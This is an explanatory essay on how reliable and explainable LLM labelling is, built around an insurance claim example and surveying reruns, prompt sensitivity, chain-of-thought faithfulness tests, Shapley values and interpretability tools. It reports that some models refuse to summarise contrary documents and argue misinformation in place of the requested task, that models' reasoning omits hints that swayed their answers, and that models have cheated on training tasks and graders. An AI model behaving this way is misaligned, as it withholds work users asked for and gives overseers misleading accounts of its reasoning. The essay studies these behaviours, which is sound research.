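Changing the wording can alter far more labels than changing the batch, but labels can also change when the run is identical. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had gpt-4.1 judge whether later papers answered each of 90 astronomy research questions, partly addressed it, posed it again without answering it, or did not address it. Mao then repeated the identical run twice at temperature zero. Three outcome labels changed in one rerun (96.7% agreement with the originals) and six in the other (93.3%).

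For the other comparisons Mao used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if the two runs assigned labels independently, each with its usual frequencies. Suppose two runs each pay 70% of claims, refuse the rest and agree on 80% of them. By chance, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of claims, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. Kappa is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

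On this scale the identical reruns scored 0.95 and 0.91. When Mao rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, kappa fell to 0.68. When Mao kept the definitions word for word but replaced the label names with neutral codes such as L1 and L2, kappa was 0.57, and the model never used the code for "posed but open". The everyday meanings of the names, and not just the definitions, had evidently affected its labels. An insurer that renamed "yes" and "unknown" to "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" might see the same effect, even though its payment rule would treat the new names exactly like the old ones.

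Mao tested one rewrite on one model, with labels that are hard to tell apart. Answers to a plainer question, such as the date of a theft, would probably change less often. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) offer broader evidence in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each, and split the instructions into six components, such as a definition of the topic, the classification rules and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Switching each component on or off gave 2⁶ = 64 prompts, which they ran on every text with seven open models.

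They measured disagreement among the 64 answers with Gini impurity, which CART also uses to choose questions for a tree. Here it is the chance that two randomly drawn prompts give different labels, and it runs from 0 to 0.5. Three human coders labelled the same texts, and the table covers the seven studies in which the coders agreed most.

| Model | Prompt disagreement, coders unanimous | Prompt disagreement, coders split |
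|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 |

For six of the seven models, changing the prompt changed the label much more often on texts the humans disagreed on. The exception, Mistral 7B, was the oldest model and was about equally unstable on both kinds of text. So sensitivity to the prompt is partly a sign that the text or the instructions are ambiguous. But even Qwen2.5 14B gave different labels under two random prompts almost 4% of the time when all three humans agreed.

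Of the six components, explicit classification rules did most to bring the models closer to the human labels, and background on the study and its data had almost no effect. Nakamura and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and ran each text ten times at temperature 1. How much random sampling affected the labels depended on the model. GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 11.2% of the texts on which the humans agreed and on 40.6% of those on which they disagreed. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.9% and 2.0%.

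### When the provider changes the model

Even if the insurer keeps the same prompt and settings, replacing the model can change the labels more than rewording the prompt would. When Mao gave the same 90 items to gpt-4o and gpt-4-turbo, their agreement with gpt-4.1 was only 0.34 and 0.20 (kappa). Both models almost never chose "answered", which gpt-4.1 chose 25 times.

Providers force such replacements on a schedule. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and advises them to test the replacement well in advance. Requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. OpenAI lists April 1, 2027 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, less than 17 months after the date in the model's name. An insurer that settles claims over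 several years will have to change models while some claims are still open. The change can affect even the first step, splitting the text into tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, has a new tokenizer that splits the same letter into more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did.

Fang and colleagues warn that hosted models may change silently, which is harder to deal with than a visible change. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse under the same name. Anthropic denied that any changes it made were meant to free computing power for other projects, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Customers who had not saved test cases and the model's earlier answers could do little to check whether it had become worse. Anthropic does make some changes to existing models public. On November 3, 2026, its release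 notes listed a text watermark, a hidden mark that identifies AI-written text, for three models that customers were already using. The watermark may never affect a one-word label, but a model's output can evidently change while its name stays the same.

### What a test result covers

If the insurer's system was right on 970 of 1,000 old claims, that figure applies only to the combination of model, prompt, label names and settings that was tested. The proof that the seven-path tree never pays without a police report on the form stays valid until someone edits the tree. The LLM system has no such guarantee that carries over from one combination to the next, so changing any part of the combination requires a new test.

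The new test should compare the answers claim by claim. Two versions that are each right on 970 claims can disagree on as many as 60 if their errors fall on different claims. Repeating the test without changing anything is also worthwhile, because if 3% to 7% of labels change between identical runs, as in Mao's reruns, a gain of one percentage point after a prompt edit may be luck. An organisation can avoid silent updates by storing an open model and running it on its own machines, but it must then keep the software and hardware fixed too.

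Perfect repeatability would not have prevented the error in the stolen bag example. "Yes" has the highest score, so a deterministic system would enter "yes" and the insurer would pay every time. Consistency is still useful, because an engineer can reproduce the error and two travellers who send identical letters get identical answers. But a system that repeats this error would still pass a test that only checks whether answers repeat.

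In Mao's experiment, the model made an error that random variation can hardly explain. As a check, Mao paired each question with papers that the search had found for a different question, so the right label should always have been "not addressed". The model still chose another label for 18 of the 90 questions, whereas identical reruns had changed the label for at most six.

People also label the same input differently. In Mao's study, the two human annotators, a non-expert and a professional team, agreed with a kappa of 0.17, while gpt-4.1 agreed with the professionals somewhat better, at 0.26. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement among their three coders on 14 political science tasks with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. The coders had no training or trial round,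 so an experienced team would probably agree more. Recent LLMs agreed with these coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

When Nakamura and colleagues wrote more explicit definitions and rules for mixed cases in one task, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent LLMs also moved closer to the humans, although two small older models did worse with the longer text. Two clerks at the insurer might well disagree about whether a report to a hotel counts as a police report. An instruction to enter "yes" only if the letter mentions contact with the police, or comes with a document from them, would settle the question for the clerks. It would probably also lower the model's score for "yes", but the insurer would have to rerun its test to check.

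## Whether the reasons an LLM writes are the reasons it acted on

A reviewer's simplest option is to ask the LLM why it entered "yes" for the police report. The model will generate a reason, probably a sensible one, the same way it generated the label, by choosing one likely token after another. It is hard to test whether that reason had any influence on the label.

### Before the label or after it

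If the insurer asks for the label first and a justification second, the justification cannot have influenced the label, because the model had already written "yes" when it began to explain. The justification could still accurately describe how the model chose the label. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's explanation was inaccurate. Researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found ordinary addition steps combined with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it said it had added the digits column by column and carried the one.

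The insurer can also ask the model to write its reasoning before the label. Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought, and models trained for reasoning write a long one before they answer. This reasoning can influence the label, since the model computes the label from all the text so far, including the text it wrote. But the letter is part of that text too, and the model may get "yes" from the letter regardless of the reasoning.

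An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. "A report to the hotel counts as a report to the police" would convince few claims handlers, but it might be a faithful account of why the model answered "yes". "The traveller reported the theft to the authorities without delay" is more plausible, but may have had nothing to do with the answer. A reader can judge plausibility by reading the explanation carefully, but checking faithfulness requires changing something and running the model again.

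### Planting a hint

The best-known test is to add a clue to the input and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In one version, they arranged the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern, even when it contained detailed arguments for a wrong answer.

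Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a current version of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say C, and begin the prompt with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Run the model again, and keep the case only if the answer has changed to C.
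4. Have another LLM judge whether the new reasoning mentions the professor.

The test counts reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. By this measure, three small models' reasoning was unfaithful in at least 80% of cases for every kind of hint. That figure is rough because the LLM judge recognised only 31% of the real mentions, and most of the mentions it reported were not real. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

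*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, a visual pattern and improperly obtained information. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did, so an organisation can't assume that one model's figure applies to another. The figures also depend on the scoring method, as three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

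Reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning and the answer they show the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two for the same 12 models. The models gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while in 0.5% they appeared only in the answer. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, none of 819 answers contained such a word. Young identified these words with a keyword search that counts any use of "source" or "pattern" as a mention of certain hints, so the exact percentages mean little. But the difference is so large that a reviewer who sees only the answer is probably missing relevant information.

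Zaman and Srivastava consider the hint test too strict. A short text has to leave out some of what influenced an answer, so reasoning that omits the professor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They had each model answer the same questions many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor. The chance was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two, and it hardly rose with more attempts when the hint was in metadata or a visual marking. This is weak support for their view, because a reviewer reads only one explanation, and a model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

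Their other argument is better. They split the effect of the hint into two parts. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint and gave the model the reasoning it had written under the hint's influence. Suppose the probability of answer C is 10% with the original reasoning and no hint, 30% with the original reasoning and the hint, and 35% with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

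With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the reasoning helped produce the answer, which counts against dismissing it as an after-the-fact excuse. But the hint had shaped that reasoning into an argument for C, and someone who read only the argument would never learn of the hint.

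### Deleting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether Claude models' answers depended on the reasoning the models wrote. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same through all of this, it is unlikely to have depended on the written reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a great deal from task to task.

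Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a version that needs no access to the weights, so it works on commercial models. They asked 16 models to reason step by step, then split the reasoning into sentences. They deleted one sentence at a time, gave the model the rest and asked for the answer again. They also gave the model each sentence alone. The table shows some of the results for labelling short reviews as positive or negative. The percentages are shares of sentences, not of reviews.

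| Model | Deleting the sentence changes the answer | The sentence alone gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% |

Basu and Chakraborty draw a sharper line than the numbers support between "decorative" reasoning like GPT-5.4's and "genuine" reasoning like o4-mini's. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

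A low figure in the middle column can also mean that several sentences are each enough for the answer. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps for a review that contained "very, very slow", including that "slow" points to a flaw, that the tone is critical and that the reviewer is dissatisfied. Any one of these leads to "negative", so deleting one doesn't change the answer. As in the orchid example, removing a single item only tests whether every sufficient reason contains it.

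Basu and Chakraborty reply that if deleting a sentence changed the answer in only 0.1% of cases, there would have to be at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which is absurd for a short review. But their formula gives a maximum number of routes, not a minimum. They reason that if k routes are each sufficient, deleting a sentence can change the answer in at most 1/k of cases. A share of 0.1% therefore allows any number of routes up to 1,000, and two sufficient sentences are enough to bring the share down to zero.

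The test also shows the model the review again, along with what remains of the reasoning. A model can read "very, very slow" and answer "negative" without using the reasoning. That would explain both of GPT-5.4's figures, and it would mean that neither is much evidence of how the model reached its original answer.

The 88.3% for o4-mini deserves at least as much suspicion as the 0.1% for GPT-5.4. Given the review and one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched the original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing between the two labels would match it about half the time. Careful reasoning by a capable model seems unlikely to produce a result so far below chance. Perhaps many of its replies contained no label that the scoring program could read, and the program counted them as changed answers. A similar error did occur when models sorted news stories by topic. An early version of the program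 misread Claude Opus's replies and reported that 73% of deletions changed its answer. The corrected figure was 3.5%.

In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same paper, Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time with one cue and 35% of the time with conflicting cues. This fits the idea that single sentences matter little in easy cases and more in close ones.

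Reasoning can also matter as a whole when no single sentence does. On school mathematics problems, Kimi-K2.5 was right 96% of the time with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting one sentence changed its answer in only 1.4% of trials. Barez and colleagues note that some models solve more problems when they write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Part of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the text's meaning. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model would rarely write reasoning with a sentence missing, so a changed answer may be a reaction to the unusual input.

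### Changing the fact that the reasoning relies on

Another test is to edit the case instead of the reasoning. Suppose the model writes that the police-report requirement is met because the traveller reported the theft to the hotel. The insurer deletes the mention of the hotel report from the letter and runs the model again. If the label is still "yes", the report was not necessary for it, even though the model gave it as the reason. If the label changes to "unknown", the report did matter, but perhaps only because of the word "reported". The insurer can check this by changing the phrase to "reported to my sister".

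The test also works in reverse. Zaman and Srivastava describe methods, by Atanasova and colleagues (2023) and others, that insert words into the input until the answer changes, then check whether the new explanation reflects those words. This resembles the hint test, but the inserted words can be an ordinary part of the case instead of a professor's tip.

Redundancy is a problem here too, since the letter may contain a second phrase that is enough for "yes". The answer may also vary randomly between runs, so the insurer should run the unedited letter several times as well. Still, this is probably the most useful of the tests for a disputed claim, because it concerns the facts of the case and requires only a few extra runs.

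### Responsible-looking reasons for changing a document

A model's stated reasons can also mislead when they are good reasons for a task other than the one it was given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models generally treat as true or acceptable, and the other contradicted it. The models had to summarise each document's content, whether or not it was true.

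Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the agreeable claims correctly 99% of the time and the contrary ones 66.7% of the time. When it reasoned first, it reported only 10.3% of the contrary claims correctly. Its most common pattern of reasoning, at 65.1% overall, was to argue that the source was misinformation and then decline to report what it said. GPT-4o tended to discuss structure and style in its reasoning without mentioning that its summary would depart from the source. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was mostly neutral, and its summaries were mostly accurate.

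Claude's stated reasons in this experiment may well have produced its output. Claude wrote that the source was unreliable, and its summary then departed from the source. But nobody had asked whether the source was reliable, and a reviewer who reads a careful discussion of misinformation may not notice that Claude wrote it instead of doing the task.

Zahraei and colleagues also asked the models to extract a document's conclusion almost word for word. Most of the open-weight models had their smallest gaps between the two versions on this task, but Claude Sonnet's gap was 45.4 percentage points, the largest in the study. The documents made claims that models treat as false or harmful, so a letter about a stolen bag is unlikely to cause this behaviour, though a medical file that records a patient's mistaken belief about a treatment might cause it.

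### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues had an LLM classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. It found that 21.7% of them relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model works, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. Their case against this practice has roughly five steps:

1. Where decisions have serious consequences, people need faithful explanations. A persuasive but unfaithful one can send them looking for the wrong fault.
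2. A faithful explanation meets four conditions. Its steps make a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning and not on some hidden factor, no important factor is missing, and the reasoning is sound.
3. Experiments keep finding chains of thought that break these conditions. Hints go unmentioned, for instance. In other cases a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment.
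4. The causes lie in how LLMs work. They process many things in parallel and can often reach the same answer by several routes, while a text is a single sequence of steps. The text can therefore describe only part of the process.
5. Some of these failures leave no sign in the text. A chain of thought can be coherent and still omit the shortcut that produced the answer.

They conclude that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a decision, and that anyone who uses it as an explanation should test it by other means.

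Two of the steps are weaker than the rest. The demand for sound reasoning is strange, because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly has to contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, shortly before they list it as a necessary condition. They also acknowledge that much of the evidence for the fourth step comes from small models. The conclusion doesn't depend on either step, because if chains of thought are sometimes unfaithful and a reader can't always tell when, the text alone can't establish why the model gave its answer.

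Defenders of written reasoning mostly accept that it may not give the reasons the model acted on, but say it can still be useful. A doctor can check a diagnosis against a textbook argument even if the model reached the diagnosis by comparing the patient with similar cases. Written reasoning can also reveal misconduct even when it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues (2025), for example, found that it exposed models cheating on their training tasks. Barez and colleagues answer that a convincing textbook argument may lead the doctor to trust the system too much, and may hide an error that the model makes repeatedly.

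Both sides have a point, because they have different uses in mind for the written reasoning. A mistake or an improper influence that appears in the reasoning is worth following up, whether or not the text is faithful. A reader who finds neither has learned much less, since the hint experiments show that models often don't mention what influenced them.

Models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing out intermediate steps. This weakens another argument that defenders make, that the text is part of the computation on such problems because a model can't solve them without it. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight through written reasoning possible are weakening. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong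 competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes at most for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Deciding whether a letter mentions the police is far easier, so a current model may not need any written reasoning to do it.

### A justification for the stolen bag

Suppose the insurer adds a "reasons" box to its form. Next to "police report: yes", the LLM writes: "The claimant reported the theft promptly on site and gives the date and the value of the bag. The reporting requirement is therefore met."

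A clerk who has the letter can check the justification against it. The traveller did report the theft, and the date and value are right. But the justification goes from a report "on site" to "the reporting requirement" without mentioning the police, and a careful clerk would notice the gap and change the entry to "unknown". This works even if the justification is unfaithful, because the clerk uses it as a guide to the letter, not as evidence about the model. A clerk without the letter has little evidence besides this gap, which would not exist if the model had written "to the authorities" instead of "on site".

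The justification doesn't show that the prompt report influenced the "yes". The model may have chosen "yes" because of the word "reported", the pressure to fill every field or the name of the label itself. If the model wrote the justification after the label, the insurer can test the justification by giving the model the same letter with "unknown" already entered and asking it to justify that label. If the justification for "unknown" is just as fluent, the fluency of the first justification was no evidence of how the model arrived at "yes".

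This matters when someone tries to fix the system. An engineer who believes the justification might add an instruction that a report to a hotel is not a police report. If the word "reported" actually caused the error, the instruction will correct the stolen-bag case, but the system may still wrongly answer "yes" for a traveller who reported a theft to the airline.

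## Word-importance scores and tools that read the model's internals

An engineer can measure which part of the letter produced the "yes" instead of asking the model. Attribution methods score how much each input feature, such as a word or a field, contributed to an output. A high score for "reported" would suggest that this word was the main cause. Other tools read the model's activations. Both can suggest likely causes, but for a single disputed decision, editing the letter and rerunning the model is currently a more direct test.

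### Shapley values

The best-known attribution score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the insurer runs four versions of the letter and records the probability of "yes" for each (the numbers are invented).

| Words in the letter | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Neither "reported" nor "hotel" | 10% |
| Only "reported" | 70% |
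| Only "hotel" | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

The effect of "reported" depends on whether the letter also contains "hotel". Adding "reported" makes a difference of 60 percentage points without "hotel" and 40 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 50. "Hotel" adds 10 points without "reported" and subtracts 10 with it, so its value is 0. The two values sum to 50 points, the combined effect of adding both words.

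For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is one half for each set.

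SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this idea to machine-learning models. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results.

### Exact for trees, approximate for LLMs

A decision tree makes v(S) easy to compute. As *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains, the program follows the case's own branch when a question concerns a feature in S. Otherwise it takes both branches and averages their results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Doing this for every set would be slow, because each additional feature doubles the number of sets. The TreeSHAP algorithm instead goes through the tree once, tracking the share of all sets that reaches each outcome.

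*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a way to calculate exact feature-importance scores (SHAP values) for tree models that reduces the number of steps from the order of TLM2ᴹ to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of outcomes per tree, M the number of features and D the depth of each tree. For 100 trees with 50 outcomes each, 30 features and a depth of ten, that is about 500,000 steps instead of 160 trillion.

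Bassan and colleagues' finding that Shapley values become hard to compute for forests and boosted trees still holds, because it concerns scores for the final class. TreeSHAP scores the sum of the trees' outputs, which is easier because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of each tree's values. Even exact scores depend on how missing features are filled in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two ways TreeSHAP can do this, using either the tree's own training splits or a separate reference dataset. The two can give different scores for the same decision.

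An LLM has no branches that would allow such a shortcut. Some methods use a neural network's weights, but for complex architectures they are only rules of thumb. The general approach is to query the model repeatedly with altered inputs. If each word can be kept or removed, a 100-word letter has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. *Shapley in Context* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring whole sections of text. American companies' risk disclosures have five headings on average, which makes 2⁵ = 32 versions, each requiring one call to the LLM.

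With more features, a program has to estimate the scores. It puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time, records each change in the output, and averages over several orders. Random variation in the LLM's answers adds noise. *llmSHAP* (2025) suggests running each version several times to reduce this noise, which requires even more calls. Considering only a few neighbouring features at a time takes fewer calls but loses some of the mathematical guarantees.

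### What a score leaves out

A reviewer can't work out the rule from the scores, even if they are exact. For example, the rule might be to pay a claim if all three, at least two, or at least one of these facts hold: the theft was within the period, there is a police report, and the value is low. For a claim with all three facts, counting missing facts as false, each fact has a Shapley value of one third under any of these rules. Only the first rule always requires a police report, so the scores don't show whether a claim could be paid without one.

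Averaging also hides how features interact. In the letter example, "hotel" scores zero, although it lowers the probability of "yes" whenever "reported" is present. A score also doesn't indicate whether the answer was right. "Reported" might well score just as high for a traveller who did go to the police.

### Stated and measured importance in credit decisions

Measuring importance scores for an LLM takes a lot of computation. Asking the model to name the features that most affect its output would be easier, if its answers were accurate. The same six researchers tested whether they are in two 2025 studies of financial data. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, October 2025) used about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub, each described by 21 features such as income and interest rate. The researchers trained LightGBM, a program that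 builds boosted trees, on 80% of the loans. Three LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters estimated the chance of repayment for the other 20% without being given any examples.

LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

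The researchers then estimated SHAP values for 250 loans. LightGBM relied most on the loan's sub-grade, a fine-grained credit rating, while all three LLMs relied most on the coarser grade. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of the chance of repayment and lowered the LLMs' estimates. The LLMs' direction looks more sensible, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM's direction is also plausible, because the sub-grade already accounts for much of the risk reflected in the rate. In the clearest mismatch between words and behaviour, all three LLMs stated that more debt relative to income makes repayment less likely, but high debt ratios raised Gemma's estimates.

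*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, December 2025) quantified such mismatches. The data covered 79,206 loans, 23,001 Hong Kong finance employees whose licences might expire, and 7,027 Polish companies, some of which went bankrupt. The researchers asked four LLMs to label each feature's impact as positive, negative or neutral, with or without a short explanation. They compared these labels with the direction of the measured effect, which they took from the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values. Random guessing would give 33% agreement.

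| Model | Agreement without an explanation | Agreement with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Asking for an explanation raised all four averages, but it lowered agreement in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The LLMs' measured effects also had little in common with LightGBM's. The two had the same sign for 55% to 60% of features, depending on the dataset, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

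AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the LLMs' assessments of features reflected names such as "profit" rather than how the models used those features. They conclude that such models need safeguards where the law requires faithful explanations of individual features.

That advice is sensible, but the agreement figures may exaggerate the problem. The prompt gave only the feature's name and asked about its impact on the classification. In the bankruptcy task, a model that called profit "positive" could have meant that profit is good for the company, but the researchers would have counted this as a claim that profit makes bankruptcy more likely. The models were also small and performed poorly, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64, so some of the measured effects may be mostly noise.

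The number of model calls required is a more lasting obstacle. Even an estimate that kept calls low took about 440 for one loan, and the December study needed roughly 1.32 million in total.

### Three tools that read activations

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into parts that people can label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and no single value has a clear meaning. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions and has to rebuild each activation from just a few of them. A person or another LLM then reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and labels it, for example as "police and crime reports". The calculation is simple enough to leave little room for made-up content, but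 the set of directions can miss features and the labels are interpretations.

An activation oracle is an LLM that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts and predicting the words around an activation. An engineer could ask such an oracle, "Does the model think the traveller went to the police?" The oracle would almost always answer, because it was not trained to express uncertainty, and its developers report that it often guesses wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the engineer learns nothing more than they would from reading the letter.

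A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words without needing a question about it (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It consists of two copies of the model trained together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A text that allows a good reconstruction must contain information about the activation, but it can also contain false details. The developers therefore advise looking for themes that recur in the texts for several input words rather than trusting individual claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details.

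These tools have uncovered some behaviours that researchers planted in models. In one test, researchers trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden habit of exploiting known flaws in the system that graded its answers. An auditing LLM with a natural-language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help in that test, though they had helped in an earlier test, where they were trained on the same data as the model.

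### CHIVE: finding causes by editing prompts

An insurer's problem is different, because nobody planted the error in the stolen-bag claim. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to study behaviour that arises naturally. It works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
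2. Another LLM, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. The same LLM proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, CHIVE collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

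In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

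The error rate stayed at about 93% when the function appeared without the rest of the program, so the surrounding code was not the cause. It fell to 57% with the names `upper` and `lower`, and to 73% when a comment explained what `max` and `min` did. Gemma was evidently relying on names that suggest the limits of a range.

A complete investigation costs one to two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test the three tools. They gave a predictor LLM a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer was "yes" if CHIVE had measured a change of at least 50 points and "no" if it had measured at most 15. In some runs, the predictor could consult one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the predictor's AUC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B.

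| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls.

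The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for three. The descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", which nobody had mentioned. Gemma had copied this default value from the instructions for an unrelated function, but the descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity.

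The earlier successes are compatible with this failure. A planted secret is easy to spot in the activations because it is foreign to the conversation. The cause of a natural error is usually an ordinary part of the input, which the predictor already has access to.

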